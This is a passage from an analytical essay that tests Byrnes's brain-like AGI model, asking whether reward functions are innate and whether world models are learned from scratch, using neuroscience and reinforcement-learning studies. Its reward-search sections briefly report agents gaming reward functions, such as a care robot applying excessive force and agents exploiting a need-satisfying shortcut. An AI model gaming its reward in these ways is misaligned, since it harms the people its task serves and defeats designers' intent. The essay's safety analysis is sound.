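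He only partly avoids the second fault. His two subsystems constantly exchange signals, and neither has a mind of its own. But Steffen and colleagues also deny that brain areas have neatly separable tasks, because what an area contributes depends on the network it is working in at the time. Their view counts against any map that gives each region one job. It doesn't settle whether some fixed rule, perhaps spread over many regions, determines what counts as a good outcome.

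Byrnes thinks that MacLean's picture can still mislead people who share the two-part view. In *A Thousand Brains*, the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins divides the brain into "old" and "new" parts and argues that fears of an AGI catastrophe are misplaced. As Byrnes reads him, Hawkins relies partly on an intuition that noble motives such as curiosity about the universe belong to the cortex, and hunger and lust to the brainstem. In Byrnes's model, all of these motives ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. A cortex by itself might well be safe, but nobody plans to build an AGI that way.

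### Cognition outside the cortex

Another objection is that such models overstate the importance of the cortex. Bechtel and Huang, in *Decentering Cognition*, argue against "cortico-centrism", the view that cognition happens mainly in the cortex and that the cortex sits at the top of a hierarchy. They describe the nervous system as a heterarchy, a network of different kinds of processors, none of which controls the whole.

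One example comes from the hypothalamus, which has hundreds or perhaps thousands of distinct cell populations. Its hypocretin neurons fire most strongly 10 to 20 seconds before an animal wakes. Activating them promotes wakefulness, and silencing them brings on deep sleep. They combine information about the time of day, stress and emotion with hormonal signals of hunger. Leptin, which is associated with being full, inhibits them, and ghrelin, which rises during fasting, excites them. Another example is the basal ganglia. By default, their output inhibits other regions, and signals from the striatum can weaken or strengthen that inhibition. This helps select movements, shifts of attention and what to keep in working memory. Cats without a cortex still show much of their ordinary behavior.

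Byrnes could accept nearly all of this. He doesn't put the cortex in charge, and the hypocretin neurons are a good example of what he calls business logic. The basal ganglia are harder to fit into his division, because a single working circuit spans both sides of it. The striatum is on the learning side, the dopamine neurons that help to train it are in the brainstem, and the placement of the pallidum is partly undecided.

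Bechtel and Huang also give a reason to distrust wiring diagrams. When the worm *C. elegans* is starving, several kinds of sensory neuron can make it retreat from the smell of octanol. When it is well fed, only one can, and researchers could produce the change by applying serotonin. The same wiring can therefore function differently, so nobody can infer the algorithm from the anatomy alone. This weakens any argument that infers Byrnes's algorithms directly from his map. It doesn't show that brains lack a reward signal, and Bechtel and Huang themselves list reward among the things that dopamine conveys.

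### Whether function can float free of tissue

The defense of the model so far has relied on algorithms and roles, which Marr places at higher levels of description than tissue. That works only if the levels are reasonably separate. In the last part of Marr's book, an imaginary questioner asks whether they are really independent, and he answers "Not really." He says the theory of what to compute is fairly independent of the other levels, but the algorithm depends on the hardware. His example is judging an object's shape from its shading. A computer can solve the proper equations in simple cases, but networks of neurons may have no easy way to do so, and people probably use a cruder method.

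Eliasmith and Kolbeck (2015), in *Marr's Attacks*, accordingly read Marr as trying to integrate the levels so that each constrains the others. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, thinks that separating the levels makes sense for digital computers, where a programmer can choose among sorting algorithms without thinking about the chip, but much less sense for brains. It also makes less sense in deep learning, where a network's architecture and learning rule often determine what it can compute. Pillow adds that Marr's own program for vision, which began from the theory of the task, led to dead ends, and that systems trained on large datasets overtook it.

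This criticism applies directly to one of Byrnes's arguments. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, and he thinks they mix their inputs in a way that is random at small scales. If so, whatever receives the mixtures can only use them by learning what they mean, which is evidence for learning from scratch. Byrnes suggests that evolution left this layer random instead of training it because neurons can easily use errors to adjust one layer of connections but have difficulty passing errors back through several. Computers don't have this difficulty, and they can also copy a finished network from one machine to another, which brains cannot do. Part of the evidence that brains learn from scratch therefore depends on a limitation of brains, so anyone who wants to apply the world-model inference to machines needs a reason that holds for machines.

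### Can anything count against the model?

A more serious objection to dividing the brain by function instead of anatomy is that defenders can reclassify counterexamples. If someone finds a patch of cortex that does something useful before any learning, a defender can say that it is "functionally" part of the Steering Subsystem. If someone finds rich learning in the hypothalamus, the defender can assign it to the Learning Subsystem in the same way. After enough replies like these, "Steering Subsystem" just means whatever supplies motivation, and the claim that all motivation comes from it is true of any possible animal. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* raises a related doubt about whether anyone can reliably match algorithms to parts of the brain when many different algorithms could do the same job.

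The definition of learning from scratch has a loophole. The commenter who brought up the animals with sewn eyelids asked Byrnes to imagine a learning rule whose first step sets every connection to its adult value. The contents would start out useless and become useful once the rule ran, so they would fit the definition even though the genome had supplied all of them. Requiring the contents to come from experience, including the body's own activity before birth, closes the loophole. The world-model inference needs this stronger condition too, because designers who wrote such a rule would have written the world model themselves.

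The same commenter complained that Byrnes was skipping a step. A researcher can start from the tissue and show that it is enough to produce a mind, or can build an abstract system, demonstrate that it does what a mind does, and then find its parts in the brain. Byrnes has an abstract system and has matched its parts to the brain, but he hasn't demonstrated that it does what a mind does. The criticism seems fair. His confidence comes mainly from good explanations of many separate facts, which don't fully replace that demonstration.

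Still, his hypothesis is substantive. He sorts brain parts by whether they learn from scratch, and only then claims that motivation ultimately comes from the parts that don't. That claim would be false if, for example, the cortex developed standards of its own that no innate signal had trained. He also rejects a popular alternative, "evolutionary pretraining", in which the cortex starts life with useful innate behaviors and then refines them.

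Byrnes also names brain regions, so evidence from newborns could count against his claim. If he is right, anything useful that a baby does without having learned it must come from outside the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He lists three questions to ask about an apparent counterexample: whether the behavior is real, whether the baby could have learned it, perhaps in the womb, and which part of the brain produces it. The first question is reasonable, because researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, and newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. But all three questions could also become excuses for dismissing counterexamples unless someone finds out the answers.

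The role reading, without the anatomical map, rules out less. It would still be false of an agent whose standards of success all shifted with what it learned, with nothing outside the learning to correct them. The reward inference needs no more than this from the brain. But someone who retreats to this reading can no longer count discoveries about the hypothalamus as support for the model while dismissing unfavourable ones as mere anatomy.

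## The first inference: a reward function specified in advance

The reward inference depends only on the brain having a scoring rule that the animal's own learning doesn't set. Byrnes thinks any brain that learns from scratch needs such a rule, and most of his argument applies to machines too.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. A learner that starts without useful content does not rank outcomes. It has no more reason to make friends than to be attacked by lions.
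2. Members of a species reliably come to seek the same kinds of things. Nearly everyone wants food, warmth and company, and hardly anyone wants the lion.
3. Experience alone cannot supply the ranking. It can teach an animal what lions do, but not that this is bad.
4. So something other than the animal's learning specifies an evaluating signal, before that learning begins.

In animals, the genome provides the ranking that the learner lacks. A machine with the same kind of learner would also lack a ranking, and because it has no genome, its designers would have to provide one.

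The first premise is slightly too strong. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave their simulated agents random starting values between −0.001 and 0.001, so each agent preferred some actions to others from its first step. But these preferences were accidental and differed between agents. Such accidents might explain one animal's preferences, but not why a whole species avoids lions, so the argument needs its second premise.

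Animals can also share a want because they share circumstances. If every animal has to drink before it can eat, animals that innately care only about food may all learn to look for water. Shared wants are therefore evidence for some evaluating signal, but not for a separate innate drive behind each want.

Byrnes supports the third premise with an example. Someone tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, and you ask why. No fact they offer will persuade you unless it concerns something you already care about. David Hume similarly argued in the eighteenth century that facts don't by themselves imply what anyone ought to do.

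The argument assumes that brains do reinforcement learning, but only in the broad sense in which psychologists first used the term. That sense covers anything like Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that animals tend to repeat what has turned out well for them. When a reader of Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) asked why he believes brains do reinforcement learning, he replied that much of the controversy is about definitions. Brains don't do it if the term covers only the algorithms that AI researchers now publish under that name.

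### One learner, two reward functions

The temporal-difference rule from the mouse's maze makes the argument concrete. With the usual discount included, it has two steps:

δ = r + γ × V(next place) − V(this place)

new V(this place) = V(this place) + α × δ

V is learned value, r is reward and α is the learning rate, as before. The prediction error, δ, measures how much better things went than the agent expected, and the discount, γ, makes later rewards count for less.

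Suppose a maze has a junction where the left passage leads to cheese and the right passage leads to a pool. A run ends at either one. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, with all values starting at 0. An experimenter sends the agent down each passage twice.

Reward function A gives 1 for the cheese and −1 for the pool. On the first trip down the left passage, δ is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the passage's value rises to 0.5. On the second trip, δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. The right passage's value falls to −0.5 and then to −0.75. The experimenter then puts the agent at the junction and lets it choose. Its world model predicts where each turn leads, so turning left is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and turning right is worth −0.675, and the agent turns left.

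Reward function B swaps the two rewards and leaves everything else alone.

| Reward function | Cheese | Pool | Value of left passage | Value of right passage | Choice at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0.75 | −0.75 | Left, to the cheese |
| B | −1 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.75 | Right, to the pool |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No preference |

All three agents have had the same experience and learned the same map. In the last row, δ is 0 at every step, so the values never change, however well the agent knows the maze. Once the agents choose for themselves, their experiences will differ, and eventually their maps will too.

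Byrnes makes the same point with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games. It gets better and better at winning Othello if the programmers reward it for winning. They could change a tiny part of the code to swap the signs of the rewards, and it would instead get better and better at losing, which is in effect a different game.

### What "hand-coded" could mean

People often call a reward function like A or B "hand-coded". That could mean that someone fixed it before learning began or wrote it out item by item, or that it never changes afterwards.

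The reward inference assumes only that someone or something fixed the reward function in advance. Designers could meet this condition with a large neural network that nobody can interpret, such as a reward model they had already trained on human judgments.

Designers can hope to inspect or design the reward only if the item-by-item claim is true. If the rule has a line about cheese, they can find that line, question it and change it. Even then, they may not be able to tell what the code rewards by reading it. Byrnes notes that a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one. They are the same because a reward function can respond only to the lies it detects.

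In brains, the reward function changes over time. Sexual desire grows at puberty, and a connection in the mouse hypothalamus strengthens with each fight the mouse wins, changing what it is inclined to do. The inference can allow this as long as the genome also sets how the drives change. Engineers could also set how an AGI's drives change. Byrnes thinks, for example, that they could probably switch off its curiosity drive once it had learned enough.

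### Which drives would designers include?

Byrnes sorts possible innate drives into three categories: those any AGI needs to become intelligent, all the other drives humans have, and drives engineers invent.

Byrnes's main candidate for a necessary drive is curiosity. An AGI that wants to invent a better solar cell will look for information if it has already learned that information helps. Until it has learned this, it needs a built-in drive to look for information. Curiosity by itself might not be enough, since an AGI could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes suspects that it will also need a drive to attend to things like human language. Newborn babies seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces. Engineers could probably build a simple equivalent, since software can already tell whether a recording contains speech.

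The other human drives include hunger, disgust, awe and fear of spiders, along with the social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. Invented drives could be anything, such as a drive to raise a bank balance or a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, though nobody knows how to write the second.

Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require compassion. If he is right, someone could build an AGI that has none, which matters a great deal for safety. His main example is high-functioning sociopaths (his term; psychologists more often speak of psychopathy). He has known a couple of them well. They understood science, language and other people, and they could carry out elaborate plans. We would call an AI that could do all of this an AGI. Such people can also answer questions about honor and justice correctly, but the answers don't motivate them. Byrnes adds that autistic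 people, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and few negative social emotions, all have general intelligence despite very different social drives.

These cases show that people with very unusual social drives can still be intelligent, but not that intelligence can develop without any social drives. Byrnes grants that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. They also grew up among people with ordinary instincts, who talked to them and taught them. A mind with no interest in people might never learn to speak. But a mind can be interested in people without caring about their welfare. The safety argument needs only the claim that intelligence is possible without such care, and sociopaths are fairly good evidence for that claim.

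The same comparison offers some hope. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that most people are intelligent without being ruthless, which suggests that some reward function produces this combination.

### Could the ranking come from experience after all?

Language models are the most obvious challenge to the third premise. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) observes that they absorb human values as well as knowledge while learning to predict human text. He calls these values acquired preferences, in contrast to the inherent values of living things. A language model can explain why making a friend is better than meeting a hungry lion, although nobody programmed a rule about either.

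But that ranking was already in the text, because people with innate drives wrote it. A model can also predict a preference without acting on it. The same model can continue a story about a character who prefers the lion, so further training or instructions must determine which preferences guide its behavior. Byrnes doesn't count language models as brain-like, but the example still shows that the third premise should be qualified to say that experience can't supply a ranking unless it already contains someone's evaluations. A brain-like AGI that read human writing would have plenty of those evaluations, but its designers would still have to give it a reason to adopt them.

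Children pick up many of their tastes and ideals from their culture, but only because they are disposed to pay attention to other people, copy them and care about their approval. Some of these dispositions must be innate, because children need them to learn from culture at all. But the innate part could be quite small, with upbringing determining most of what people want. Designers who built an AGI this way might understand every line of its reward function and still have little idea what it would come to value.

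*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) suggests instead that value comes from self-organization. It argues that reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given, while homeostatic theories derive it from the body's set points, such as a healthy temperature. Evolution explains the set points, but only once there are things that maintain and copy themselves. For the starting point, the paper proposes two chemical processes that would each stop if left alone. One makes catalysts, the other encloses them in a container, and each keeps the other going. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting without anyone having set it a goal.

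Even if this is how value began, a mouse inherits its hunger and doesn't have to repeat the process. Hamidi and Deacon agree that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets its standards from its engineers, and they regard an added curiosity drive as just one more human-designed objective.

One of Hamidi and Deacon's ideas challenges this inference more seriously. Some neuroscientists propose that patterns of neural activity copy themselves, vary and compete within a single brain, and Hamidi and Deacon suggest that these patterns could include reward functions. An animal's reward function would then develop partly during its lifetime. In the model they cite, however, a pattern spreads according to how well it solves a problem, so something must already score the solutions. Survival could do this across generations, but a dead animal can't learn from its mistake, so an animal needs an innate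 signal to do the scoring while it is still alive. Heylighen gives the example of a bitter taste, which makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

Both papers also question whether a single number can represent what an animal needs. Suppose that a day of foraging brings one meal and a 2 percent risk of death, a day at home brings neither, and the animal must keep its average daily risk to 1 percent. To get the most meals within that limit, it should forage on half its days. Suppose instead that each day gets a single score, equal to meals minus *k* times the risk. If *k* is below 50, foraging every day scores best. If *k* is above 50, staying at home every day scores best. At exactly 50 all schedules tie, so no value of *k* makes foraging half the time the single best plan. This is a good reason to doubt that reward is always one number, but it doesn't make the standard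 any less innate. The designers of a machine might have to specify several scores and limits instead of one sum.

### Reward functions found by search

Nobody wrote the human reward function. Evolution arrived at it by trial and error, and engineers could use a search too. Singh and colleagues defined what such a search should look for. An agent with reward function *r* learns in an environment drawn at random, and this produces a life history, *h*. A separate fitness function, *F*, scores that history. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average fitness:

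r* = the *r* that maximizes E[F(h)]

A designer cares about an agent's fitness but trains the agent with a reward, and the best reward may differ from fitness. In an experiment meant to show this, simulated agents were placed in a small grid of four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. After eating, an agent was not hungry for one time step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

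The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalized thirst, although thirst was not part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst, and a penalty of about 0.04 worked best. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agents kept their thirst down but ate less.

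The food and water were in different corners for different agents. A fixed reward function could include the importance of water, which never changed, but each agent had to learn where the water was. Byrnes sees the same division of labor between the genome and learning within a lifetime.

A reward function found this way would still be fixed before each agent's learning began, so the inference would need only a small change of wording, to say that the designers choose the reward function rather than write it themselves. Whether people could understand the function would depend on what kinds of function the search covered. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a search through symbolic formulas meant to find reward functions that people could interpret. But short rules can be misleading too. The best reward function in the food-and-water experiment gave 1.0 for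 being thirsty after eating and only 0.5 for not being thirsty. These values seem to favor thirst, but agents were so rarely in either state that the values probably had little effect.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) shows both the use and the limits of a readable result. The agents had to find keys and open doors in small grid worlds. Each candidate reward function was twelve numbers that set how much the agent gained from seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or using a door or box. On a task that the search had not included, agents with the chosen function had an average success rate over training of 0.457, against 0.004 for agents with only the task's own reward. An older reward function did better, at 0.768, but its designer had specified which key and door events mattered.

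Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with a new action that instantly satisfied all their needs. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136. He had been able to predict this from the numbers before he ran the test. Each need started at 0.5, so satisfying all four at once gave a reward equal to the sum of their weights times 0.5², or about 0.64, the most that these drives could give in a whole episode. Being able to read the reward function helped only once someone had thought of the shortcut. The search couldn't select against it because none of the training environments contained it.

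Researchers now also have language models write reward functions as ordinary code, train an agent with each one, and revise the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a model that wrote eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button. The resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 percent. Such rewards often beat those that people write, but the study also found agents that scored well on the benchmark in ways nobody wanted. A simulated care robot that was supposed to scratch an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Of 67 agents that learned to walk or crawl, nine scored above 75 percent, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Even with a model writing the reward functions, the designers still needed a good way to judge the results.

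Some methods go further and change the reward function while the agent learns. Metoyer cites work by Zeyu Zheng and colleagues, whose agents have an additional reward that the algorithm adjusts to improve performance on the original task. The inference is false of this additional reward, which is learned, but still true of the task reward, which the designers specified and the algorithm uses to correct the learned one. A designer who inspected only the learned reward on the first day would know little about what it would be a month later.

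Search also takes many training runs. Metoyer's search needed 1,560 to choose among 240 candidates, which is feasible in a grid world but probably not when each run means training an AGI. Developers would more likely search with small agents and give the resulting reward function to a large one. The large agent could take many more actions, and some of them might work like the action that satisfied every need at once.

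## The second inference: a world model learned from experience

A reward function, whether people write it or find it by search, can depend only on things its designers can locate. If the world-model inference is right, they won't be able to locate the AGI's own concepts, so the programmer who wants a cure for Alzheimer's disease has to reward a proxy for it.

### Three separate claims

People who discuss learning from scratch often conflate three claims. The *random-start claim* is that the learning parts of the brain begin with contents that are useless to the animal. The *learned-content claim* is that most of what those parts contain in an adult came from experience. The *unknown-address claim* is that nobody can tell in advance which neuron, or which unit of an artificial network, will represent which thing.

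The safety conclusion requires only the unknown-address claim, which can be true or false regardless of the other two. For example, a program that learns to name animals in photographs may start from random weights and learn everything it knows, but its programmers know exactly what its seventh output stands for because they trained that output on pictures labeled "giraffe". Another network may start with useful, non-random weights found by a long search, yet its designers may not know what any unit inside it stands for.

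Starting from random weights makes it more likely that a designer won't know where a concept is stored, because nothing makes the same concept settle in the same place in two networks with different starting weights. But a critic who refutes the claim that learning starts from random weights still has to show that a designer could find the useful contents.

### One cortex, many jobs

Different parts of the adult cortex handle vision, hearing, movement and language. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that they all run roughly the same algorithm, with local differences in settings and wiring. As evidence, he points out that three-layer cortex changes gradually into six-layer cortex, which would be odd if the two ran unrelated algorithms. If one algorithm does all these jobs, it presumably learned them from different inputs, much as one type of artificial network can learn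 to produce text, music or robot movements.

The genome's small size could also explain why the cortex is uniform. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), which argues for innate knowledge, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also suspects that the cortex repeats one basic circuit, but he points out that a small genome can specify a large brain only by reusing patterns. Such a genome would produce a fairly uniform cortex whether or not the cortex was useful from the start. However, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, note in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that identical modules can't hold specialized knowledge. If the cortex is one module repeated, a rat's innate fear of the smell of foxes must come from outside the cortex.

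Rewiring experiments are better evidence because they change the input but not the genes. In work published in 2000, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibers from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then received visual signals, and many of its neurons came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. The researchers also trained ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The auditory cortex wasn't a perfect substitute, since its visual maps were less orderly than normal ones.

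These results suggest that what a patch of cortex represents depends heavily on its input. But in an ordinary ferret, the genome also controls where the fibers from the eye go, so the rough location of the visual cortex is predictable. The unknown-address claim is therefore much safer for individual neurons than for whole regions.

### The genome arithmetic

Another argument for learning compares the size of the genome with the number of connections in the brain. Zador's figures are:

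- The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and so carries at most 2 bits, which gives 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections.
- Naming the target of one connection means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.
- A full list of connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

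The list is about 600,000 times too big for the genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a list of its wiring would take roughly 58,000 bits and would easily fit in its genome, which can hold about 200 million. Worms of the same strain do have largely the same wiring.

So the human genome can't contain a list of connections. But that doesn't show that experience must supply the content, because a short code can specify a large structure. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" will wire up a grid of any size. A grid isn't much use to an animal, though, so the question is whether a short code can specify a large network that does something useful.

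Shuvaev and colleagues tested this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They gave each of its units a ten-bit label. A second, much smaller network represented the genome. It took the labels of two units and returned the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and rebuilt the large network from it. They repeated this cycle 500 times.

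| How the large network started | Numbers in the "genome" | Compression | Digits correct before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | none | none | 10% |
| Built from a very small genome | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% |
| Built from a larger genome | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% |

Ordinary training brought the large network to 98 percent. On the video game BeamRider, a network built from a code 3,570 times smaller than itself played almost perfectly from the start.

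These tasks are easy, and the compression is far short of 600,000-fold, but the experiment still shows that the arithmetic can't establish the random-start claim. The arithmetic also gives little support to the unknown-address claim. An address takes only 37 bits, so the genome could hold a thousand of them in less than a thousandth of one percent of its space. The difficulty in pointing to a concept this way is that the concept may not be at that address, or may not exist at all.

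### The case for innate knowledge

Zador argues that most animal behavior doesn't come from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Different species of deer mouse dig different burrows, and a pup raised by another species still digs like its biological parents.

There is an obvious evolutionary reason for this. Shuvaev and colleagues express it with a simple model of survival:

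p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p is the chance that the animal is still alive, c is the fraction of the time it does the right thing, and α is how dangerous mistakes are. Suppose t is measured in days and α is 0.1. An animal that performs at 98 percent from birth has a 94 percent chance of surviving its first month. One that starts at 50 percent and improves steadily to 98 percent has only about a 45 percent chance. If evolution could give the cortex a head start like this, I would expect it to do so.

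The paper acknowledges that the model doesn't explain why so many young mammals are helpless for so long. The model also doesn't specify where in the brain the head start should be. Byrnes mainly objects that Zador's argument treats the brain as a single thing, when the brainstem could be responsible for most of the innate behavior.

Two of Zador's examples do concern parts that Byrnes thinks learn from scratch. One is the hippocampus, which maps a rat's surroundings using cells that fire when the rat is in particular places. Rat pups form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the capacity is innate. But which cell stands for which place depends on experience, and the assignments change when the rat enters a new environment. A brain can evidently have a lot of innate structure without fixing in advance which cells will stand for what.

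The other example is a patch of human cortex that specializes in faces. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one, which suggests that this specialization is partly innate. Someone who knew where the patch was could find something related to faces, but not the concept of a particular person.

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke goes further, arguing that infants have "core knowledge", early systems for representing objects, places, numbers, agents and social partners. In an experiment she ran with colleagues, newborns about two days old heard repeated sequences of sounds, then looked longer at pictures with a matching number of items. Byrnes often answers claims about infants by pointing out that a three-month-old has already had 4 million waking seconds to learn. That answer is much weaker for a two-day-old. Byrnes could still attribute the ability to the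 brainstem, and looking times alone can't show whether that is correct.

Spelke's view matters more for safety than most innatist views because a designer would want a reward function to refer to something close to agents and social partners. If she is right, and these systems are at predictable locations in the cortex, the unknown-address claim is false for a few very general concepts.

### Activity before experience

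Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, and Byrnes suggests that these might act as artificial training data. If so, the neurons that respond to lines in animals with sewn eyelids may have learned to do so, though their responses look innate. When Byrnes asked the commenter who had brought up those animals whether the cortex would develop normally without the waves, the commenter replied that blocking them disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Even in mutant mice whose waves are only less coordinated, neurons develop disordered responses and the animals fail to track moving stripes.

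Byrnes can therefore count this as learning, but the genome determines the input that the learning uses. The genome can give every animal similar content in this way without specifying any individual connection. In this case, the cortex's maps of line angles have the same general pattern in distantly related species, but the exact layout differs from one animal to the next.

Brain organoids are small clumps of human brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, and they have no eyes. *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids* (2022) describes spontaneous firing in them and a few strong connections among many weak ones. In 2025, Tjitse van der Molen, Tal Sharf and colleagues reported that some cells in organoids fire in a consistent order, and interpreted this order as a preconfigured pattern that needs no sensory experience.

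If "random" means "without structure", these findings count against a random start. But an organoid has no body or surroundings for its firing patterns to represent. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki compares such early patterns to a dictionary of nonsense words that later gain meaning through experience. Byrnes doesn't dispute this. An individual's history determines what each pattern comes to represent, so a designer who knew all the initial patterns still couldn't tell what any of them would mean.

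The same commenter, who had asked when a growing brain counts as "initialized", doubted that the question has an answer, because there is no moment when setup ends and learning begins. Neurons fire while they are still connecting to each other. The firing strengthens some connections and eliminates others, and the new wiring changes the firing.

This seems right, and it makes the random-start claim hard even to state precisely. The unknown-address claim doesn't depend on a starting moment. Researchers can test it by checking whether the same neuron does the same job in genetically identical animals. Byrnes's post cites evidence that, at least in fruit flies, such animals differ in which inputs reach which cells of the mushroom body, the fly's main learning structure.

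### Newborn opossums and rats without a cortex

Byrnes's series describes a circuit that learns to predict a blow to the face when someone shouts "Fore!", and so makes a golfer flinch. One reader asked why evolution couldn't set some of the circuit's connections in advance, so that it worked a little from birth and improved with practice.

The reader offered the newborn Virginia opossum's climb to the pouch as an example of behavior that seemed too complex for the brainstem and too early to be learned. The opossum is born after 11 to 13 days of gestation, climbs into its mother's pouch and attaches itself to a teat. The reader argued that a blink or a sucking reflex might be a fixed response to a single stimulus, but that finding a route past obstacles is not.

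Byrnes replied that the brainstem might manage it by following a smell and turning at random after bumping into something. He also cited a 1982 experiment in which rat pups appeared to suckle normally after researchers removed their cortex. He admitted that this wasn't conclusive, since the pups still had other parts of the brain that learn, such as the striatum.

The opossum is a poor example for the reader's side, because the evidence favors Byrnes. In *Influence of Temperature on Motor Behaviors in Newborn Opossums (Monodelphis domestica)*, Corriveau-Parenteau, Beauvais and colleagues (2019) studied a smaller species that makes a similar climb. They removed the whole forebrain, including the hypothalamus, from newborns and squirted cold liquid at the snout. The forelimbs moved, sometimes in the alternating rhythm that a newborn uses to climb. The main layers of this species' cortex don't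 begin to form until three days after birth, according to *Expression of TrkC Receptors in the Developing Brain of the Monodelphis opossum*, so the cortex can hardly be directing the climb. The experiment didn't show that the brainstem can find a teat, and *Non-uniform temporal scaling of developmental processes in the mammalian cortex* notes that researchers still debate which level of the nervous system controls newborn marsupials.

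Newborn mice are a harder case for him. *A genetically-defined population of amygdalofugal neurons promotes suckling and early postnatal growth* (Moore, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a group of cells in the central amygdala that were active when two- and three-day-old pups suckled, but not when they huddled or received milk through a tube. Anatomists usually group this region with the striatum, which would make it one of Byrnes's learning parts. When the researchers destroyed about half of the cells, the pups sucked more slowly, took longer to attach to a nipple and weighed 14 percent less at two weeks.

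The behavioral tests took place 9 to 12 days after birth, so the cells might have acquired their role through learning by then. *The Experience of Being Born* argues that even a newborn's first suckling may depend on learning, some of it during birth. The way Moore and colleagues identified the cells should worry Byrnes more. They used two genetic markers, and in one part of the central amygdala, 73 percent of the cells with both markers were active during suckling. A genome could in principle target those cells by type, without any information about the individual mouse.

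### Would the main lessons survive?

Byrnes wrote that he would bet against partly hardwired predictors, but that nothing important in his series would change if they existed. He gave five reasons, and some hold up better than others.

- **The brain would still need a learning algorithm.** This is true, and the reader's proposal includes one.
- **It would still need signals to train that algorithm.** This is true as well. A flinching circuit can improve only if some signal registers whether the blow landed.
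- **The genome still couldn't rely on what any particular neuron will stand for.** This is too strong. To give the flinching circuit a head start, the genome has to connect it to an input with a stable meaning, such as cells that detect a fast-growing shape. The proposal works only if at least a few neurons have known addresses.
- **Instincts with fixed triggers would still need a separate sensory system that doesn't learn.** This holds if learning can overwrite the hardwired connections. If some of them stayed fixed for life, the same circuit could do both jobs.
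- **More than 99.99 percent of the information in the adult network would still come from learning.** On Zador's figures, the genome could supply at most 0.0002 percent of the information in a full list of connections. But some of the rest comes from chance, as Byrnes himself argues for the cerebellum. The amount of information is also a poor guide to its importance, since 1,973 numbers gave the digit network nearly all of its skill.

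The safety conclusion depends on the point about what neurons stand for, which needs rewording. A genome can specify which neurons stand for a few simple things, like a looming shape, and still be unable to specify which ones stand for anything the animal has to learn about first. With that change, Byrnes's reply works for the reader's modest proposal, but it wouldn't work for an innate concept of a social partner.

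### How much innate content would break the inference

Whether this inference holds depends on which concepts are innate, not on the number of innate bits. Designers can write code that refers to a concept inside an AGI only if the network already contains that concept in a known place and the concept keeps its meaning as the AGI learns. A million innate edge detectors would not weaken the inference, because nobody wants to reward an AGI for seeing edges. But a single innate representation of a person being better off, if it were stable and designers could find it, would make the inference fail for the kind of concept that matters most.

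Nothing in the evidence from animals comes close to that. The best candidates are faces, suckling and perhaps Spelke's agents, all of which, unlike Alzheimer's disease, were useful to an animal's ancestors for millions of years. A reward function might use a detector for faces or agents as an ingredient, as imprinting seems to in young birds, but it would still need a way to get from that detector to human welfare.

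Engineers, unlike evolution, could also reserve a unit and train it on labeled examples, as with the giraffe output. They would know where that unit is, but it would learn whatever separates the labeled examples, and the AGI may form a better concept elsewhere and use that for planning.

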